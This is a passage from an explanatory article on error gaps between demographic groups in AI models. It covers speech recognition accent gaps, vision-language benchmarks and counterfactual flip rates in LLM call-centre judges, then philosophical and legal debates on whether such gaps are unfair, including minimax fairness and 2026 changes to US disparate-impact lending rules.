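| Whisper-large-v3 | 19.0% (Indian) | 3.6% (Canadian) | 15.4 points | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion | 11.1% (Indian) | 4.1% (Canadian) | 7.0 points | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion | 8.0% (African) | 4.4% (Australian) | 3.6 points | 1.8 |
| Granite, 2 billion | 10.4% (Indian) | 3.1% (Canadian) | 7.3 points | 3.3 |
| Granite, 8 billion | 16.1% (African) | 4.3% (Canadian) | 11.8 points | 3.7 |

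The larger Qwen3-ASR model had a narrower accent gap than Wav2Vec2 by every measure, but a higher error ratio between Black and White speakers. Its accent gap was also narrower than the smaller Qwen3-ASR model's by every measure. In the other two model families, the largest model had a wider accent gap than the second-largest and made more errors on the worst-served accent.

Whisper's setback occurred because Whisper-large-v3 often added words that nobody had said when it transcribed Indian-accented speech. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", and sometimes repeated a phrase many times. These insertions amounted to 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with 1.5% for Whisper-medium and about 1% for large-v3 on American accents. Without them, the error on Indian accents falls steadily with model size, from 14.4% to 11.7% to 9.4%, so the larger models did recognize the accent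 better. The test included only 511 recordings with Indian accents, and a few long repetitions could account for many of the added words.

This can't be attributed to size alone, because Whisper-large-v3 also receives more detailed audio than the smaller versions, with 128 frequency bands instead of 80. But Whisper-medium did better than Whisper-small on all six accents, and both receive 80 bands.

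The two sizes of Granite make a cleaner comparison in one respect, because they use the same component to process sound and differ mainly in the language model. The larger Granite model did worse on five of the six accents. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that heavy compression of the sound limits what a larger language model can add. Any detail lost in compression becomes noise for a language model of any size.

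Their evidence for this is suggestive. Among three models with roughly 2 billion parameters, the accent ratio rose with compression, from 1.8 to 2.0 to 3.3. But the models come from different developers and learned from different data, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the design. The ethnicity ratio was lowest in the most heavily compressed of the three.

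Which age group is hardest to transcribe also depends on the model. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-medium (11.8%) and the lowest with the larger Qwen3-ASR (2.8%). They read from the same set of sentences in both tests, so their recordings can't be inherently the hardest.

Poor audio can hide a gap between groups or widen it. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording, the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups fell for every model because errors rose so much for everyone. Moderate background noise widened the accent gap in the larger Qwen3-ASR model. Error rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones, which raised the accent ratio from 1.8 to 3.0. Tests on clean audio may therefore understate the gap that users experience.

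Speech models can also do worse on regional dialects within one country. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found that Whisper-large-v3 had an error of 3.6% on a standard collection but did worse on speakers from north-east and south-east Scotland. Further training, which adds relevant data but not capacity, reduced the difference. Part of the original difference may be an artefact. The standard collection may have been in Whisper's training data, and some of the "errors" on Scottish speech may only be differences in transcription style.

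### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a text answer. They are far larger than the image networks in the previous section, and they are trained on much more varied data. Tan, Hu and Zhang included four families in their February 2026 benchmark, each in three sizes, with models ranging from 4 billion to 109 billion parameters. They tested each model on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person in a photograph has wavy hair, without training it on the task.

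The large models had higher average accuracy, but their gaps between groups were similar to those of networks trained for each task. Within the benchmark, model size was only weakly related to fairness, and design or training method usually mattered more. The Llama family did well on average but was especially prone to dataset-specific biases.

If average accuracy rises while the gap stays the same, the worst-served group may still benefit from larger models. The Llama series combines models from two generations, so the size comparison may partly reflect differences between generations. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

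### Unequal accuracy and changed answers

Many studies of bias in language models change a name or another detail that should be irrelevant and check whether the model's answer changes. This is different from measuring an error gap.

Call centres use language models to judge their staff, with questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) measures how often 18 language models flip a yes-or-no judgement when a transcript is altered. The study used 3,000 real transcripts and altered versions of each. Some versions changed the agent's name and pronouns, while others added a note about past performance or made the agent's wording more polite.

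Judgements flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of pairs, depending on the model. Notes about past performance had the strongest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Larger models with more training to follow human preferences tended to flip less often, though the models with the fewest flips were not necessarily the most accurate.

The flip rate can be zero even when the error gap is large. Suppose a call centre's transcription software garbles the speech of agents with strong accents, so a language model misjudges 20% of their calls and 5% of everyone else's. Changing the names in the transcripts might not change any judgements, which would make the flip rate zero, but the error gap would still be 15 percentage points. A model that answers "yes" to every question would also have a flip rate of zero.

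Changing a name can also flip judgements without changing the error rate. If it flips 10% of judgements, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the error rate is the same under both names. The flip rate still limits this kind of gap. Flipping 10% of judgements can change the error rate by at most 10 percentage points, and only if all the flips go in the same direction.

That limit covers only the effect of the altered detail on the same set of calls, not differences in how real groups speak or how well the software transcribes them. The lower flip rates of larger models are therefore evidence that they respond less to irrelevant details, but not that they judge every group's calls equally well. Measuring that would require knowing the correct answer for each call and comparing error rates between agents who actually belong to the different groups.

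## Whether an error gap caused by difficulty is unfair

If one group is harder to classify, that explains an error gap but doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that, partly because they assume different things about what a developer could change.

### Gaps that no model could avoid

On one view, a model is fair if it predicts as well for each group as the features allow. Any remaining gap comes from the data, and forcing the error rates to match only adds mistakes. The philosopher Brian Hedden supports part of this view with an example, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Everyone receives a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above 50%. Suppose each coin in group A has either a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads, and each coin in group B has either a 60% or a 40%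 chance. The algorithm will be wrong for about 10% of people in A and 40% in B. Nobody could predict the tosses better, and it's hard to see how the algorithm is unfair to anyone in B. Hedden concludes that most statistical criteria of fairness are not necessary for fairness.

The argument works for coins because the algorithm has all the information there is about them. A real classifier rarely does, so part of its error gap usually comes from misfit or variance. The argument applies only to the part that comes from noise. That part is hard to measure, as Chen and colleagues' inconsistent estimates showed.

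Even if Hedden is right that some unequal error rates are fair, it doesn't follow that every gap a model can't avoid is fair. The features may carry little information about a group because of how someone chose to measure people.

### Gaps that reflect earlier injustice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a model's predictions can be unjust regardless of the decisions people make with them. By their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

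They start from the empirical claim that people who design sensors, censuses and medical studies tend to treat better-off groups as the normal case, so these tools work worse for everyone else and help sustain the original injustice. If that is true, developers have two reasons to prioritize disadvantaged groups: to remedy past injustice and to avoid contributing to more. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because of how cameras handle light. No model, however large, can remove the noise caused by detail the camera fails to record, but a manufacturer could have built a better camera.

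Lazar and Stone object to avoidable underperformance, not to every gap. In their view, a gap is less unjust when it has an innocent statistical cause, and worse when its cause is more objectionable or a more powerful organization endorses the model. They accept that there is no injustice in Hedden's coin example, where nothing is at stake and neither group is disadvantaged. But they think it would start to seem unfair if people had to play repeatedly for real benefits and burdens.

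Much of the disagreement with Hedden's side therefore depends on what counts as avoidable. If the features are fixed, the noise is unavoidable and the two views may agree about many gaps, but the same gap may be unjust if someone could have recorded better features.

The principle doesn't specify how large a loss is "disproportionate", so two people who accept it could still disagree about whether one group should lose a point of accuracy so that another can gain two. Lazar and Stone's principle also protects disadvantaged groups, which are not always the groups with more errors. In the Adult census data, classifiers make more mistakes about men's incomes than women's, but the principle gives no reason to prioritize men unless they are disadvantaged.

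Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, raise a different objection by comparing two systems that send police patrols to neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses evenly distributed cameras to detect crimes in progress. Both operate in the same unjust society and send more patrols to minority areas, but the first seems less fair. Loi and colleagues argue that the principle can't explain this difference in fairness, which would remain even if the two systems had equal false positive rates.

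They propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Camera footage would be, but past crime locations might not be if segregation and disinvestment are what concentrate crime in certain areas. They recommend more caution about punishing people on evidence that fails this test. Under this test, a chest X-ray obscured by breast tissue raises little concern, since the tissue would obscure it in a just society too. But the test can't show whether a hospital should have ordered a better scan, so it supplements Lazar and Stone's principle more than it replaces it.

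### Helping the worst-served group

Minimax fairness requires making the error of the worst-served group as low as possible. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add that the model must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available model is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. They call this avoiding unnecessary harm. Under these criteria, a gap can remain if closing it would only hurt the better-served groups.

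In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) find such a model by treating training as a game between a learner and a regulator. The learner fits a model that minimizes the weighted sum of the groups' errors. The regulator then increases the weights of groups with high error, and the learner fits another model. After many rounds, the final classifier uses one of these models, chosen at random, for each prediction. It doesn't need a person's group as an input.

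The case against requiring equal error rates is that the requirement can hurt some people without helping anyone. Suppose a skin cancer test misdiagnoses 50 of every 1,000 patients in group A and 80 of every 1,000 in group B, and no available method can lower B's error. The only way to equalize the rates is to misdiagnose 30 more of every 1,000 patients in A, which helps nobody in B.

Diana and colleagues found an even worse result on the COMPAS reoffending data, with groups defined by race and sex. Their minimax model had error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. An algorithm that required equal error gave every group a rate of 38% to 39%, so even the worst-served group's error rate rose by about six points. Equal error shouldn't require so large an increase. If groups don't overlap, one can start from the minimax model and add random mistakes to the better-served groups until their error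 matches the highest. This is still levelling down, but it leaves the worst-served group no worse off.

Minimax fairness can also require large trade-offs. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care for eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy for worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% |
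| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The last step lowered average accuracy by almost four points and did not help the worst-served group. The minimax model had already lowered it by 13 points. Martinez and colleagues defined the groups partly by whether patients survived, because ordinary training predicted poorly for patients who died. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from predicting death more often, which increases false alarms about survivors. The improvement isn't clear evidence of a smaller gap between ages or ethnicities.

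Another difficulty is that the worst-served group has absolute priority, even when nearly all its error comes from noise. A model that reduced B's error from 30% to 29.9% and raised A's from 10% to 20% would count as an improvement. Diana and colleagues offer a more flexible version, in which the developer sets a limit that no group's error may exceed and minimizes overall error within it. They point out that loosening the limit slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot.

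Minimax fairness at least doesn't discount a group for being small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticizes measures that weight a group's results by its size, since a model can then pass while serving a tiny group very badly. It also proposes giving worse-off groups at least the same weight as others, a weaker requirement than giving them priority. However, a small group's error is harder to estimate. Martinez and colleagues also assume that the labels are trustworthy. If many of B's labels are wrong, a minimax model may lose accuracy on A to fit those mistakes.

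### When groups compete for the same places

The objection to levelling down assumes that worse predictions for one group don't help the other. This is true of diagnosis but not of a competition for jobs or university places. In *Bayesian Injustice*, Dorst describes a university department that knows the prestigious schools and their referees well, so it can judge applicants from those schools more confidently. Other applicants lose out even if they are equally good on average and the selectors have no prejudice.

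*Bayesian Injustice* illustrates the problem with coins that land heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. The same odds can describe applicants. Suppose a department has 200 places and two groups of 900 applicants, and half of each group is strong. Each piece of evidence is favourable for two-thirds of strong applicants and one-third of weak ones. The department has two independent pieces of evidence about each applicant in group A but only one about each applicant in group B.

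| Evidence used | Places for A | Places for B | Strong applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available evidence | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| One piece for everyone | 100 | 100 | 133 |
| Two pieces for everyone | 100 | 100 | 160 |

These are expected numbers. About 250 members of A have two favourable pieces of evidence, and 80% of them are strong. Only two-thirds of the members of B with one favourable piece are strong, so A fills every place. Ignoring A's second piece of evidence makes the department's judgements of A worse, but it gives B 100 places.

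Levelling down therefore does benefit B here, but the department admits 27 fewer strong applicants. The last row is better, because B gains the same number of places and the department admits as many strong applicants as before. This requires the department to collect more evidence about B, which may be costly. Mortgage lending is an intermediate case, because lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to give, but minority applicants still lose approvals because of unreliable credit scores.

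### Better measurement in medicine

Petersen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medicine. They consider levelling down especially undesirable there, and see no reason in principle why hospitals couldn't equalize performance by improving predictions for the worse-served group. This may take better data as well as more of it.

Petersen and colleagues recommend first checking the labels and how patients entered the dataset, since problems with either can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier's true error is 5% in each of two groups, but 5% of the test labels are wrong at random in one group and 20% in the other. Its measured error will be 9.5% in the first group and 23% in the second. Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial system that used past healthcare costs to represent patients' needs. It underestimated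 the needs of some racial groups, whose costs were lower because they had less access to care.

Developers can choose a remedy only once they know whether the gap comes from under-representation, the design of the model or a harder task. The remedy could include a new measurement, more patients from the worse-served group or a different training method. Fairness algorithms can help when training has favoured the majority, but not when the task is harder for one group.

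Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general method for finding the cause, which they see as the largest gap in the research. This seriously limits their advice, because a hospital could pay for new scans and then discover that it only needed data from more patients. The developer may also be unable to order new measurements. *One Size Fits None* (2025) recommends reporting performance for each subgroup, so that doctors can take it into account when using a model. The paper also calls for removing barriers to taking part in clinical research, which would improve the data for future models.

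### Choosing a more complex model

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the population, and a simple model has a lower error rate for group A than for group B. The developer can replace it with a complex model that reduces errors for both groups but helps group A more. The developer could also train the complex model with extra weight on group B.

| Model | Error, A | Error, B | Gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
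| Simple | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 12.0% |
| Complex | 4% | 17% | 13 points | 6.6% |
| Complex, extra weight on B | 5% | 16% | 11 points | 7.2% |

Someone who cares only about the size of the gap would keep the simple model, which is the worst of the three for both groups. Someone who wants the best use of the features would reject it and probably choose the unweighted complex model, which makes the fewest mistakes overall. But the standard "as well as the features allow for each group" doesn't settle the choice between the two complex models, since each is better for one group. Under minimax fairness, the weighted model is preferable because it has the lowest error for B.

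For Lazar and Stone, the answer depends on which group is systematically disadvantaged. If it is B, the developer should prefer the weighted model, provided that a one-point loss for A is proportionate to a one-point gain for B. Even then, the model would not be just if better data could cheaply reduce B's error further. If A is the disadvantaged group, the unweighted model is the natural choice.

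All these verdicts could change if the model is used to allocate a limited number of places. Predictions for B improve under either complex model, but predictions for A improve more, so strong members of A may become easier to identify and take places from members of B.

Better predictions can also benefit a disadvantaged group more when they change how an institution works. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls this "disparate benefit" and gives the example of pretrial detention. If courts jail 10% of defendants in group A and 20% in group B, and better predictions let them halve both rates without more crime, B's rate falls by ten points and A's by five, whatever happens to the error gap. Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with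 what happens to people. These are good reasons to look at what people do with a system's predictions and not judge it by its error gap alone, though an error that misses a patient's cancer harms the patient fairly directly.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in American lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Until July 2026, the regulation also covered unintentional discrimination. According to the official commentary, quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group. The exception was a practice that met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. Such means are known as a less discriminatory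 alternative.

Under this test, a lender would have struggled to defend a model if a more accurate one also rejected fewer minority applicants. But the test covered the effects of lending practices, such as rejections, rather than error gaps themselves. A model with a smaller error gap could still reject more minority applicants.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one way to look for alternatives. The lender considers only models that are accurate enough and picks the one with the smallest disparity between groups, such as the difference in average predicted risk. The method measures disparity among all applicants, including rejected applicants, whose repayment nobody can observe. A more flexible class of models gives the lender more candidates, but the lender also needs enough data to tell which ones are accurate.

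Federal credit regulation no longer requires this search. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for unintentional discriminatory effects. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page summarizes the change, which took effect on July 21 according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

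Lenders may still have to consider alternatives under other laws. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the CFPB rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws unchanged. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

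On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such lawsuit. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

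One argument for liability is that model providers don't bear the harm their models' mistakes cause. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that this harm falls on marginalized groups, whose members more often receive mistaken high-risk ratings. Making providers pay for it would give them a reason to improve their predictions. This argument is strongest for misfit and variance, which providers can reduce themselves, and for noise that better measurement could remove.

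European law may address error gaps more directly. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that unequal predictive performance could itself count as discrimination where EU discrimination law applies, for example when a model is too simple to fit a minority whose data differ from the majority's. The paper presents this as an argument rather than settled law. If it is right, switching to a model that fits the minority better would be a way to avoid discriminating, and would not need the special justification that EU law requires for favouring a group.
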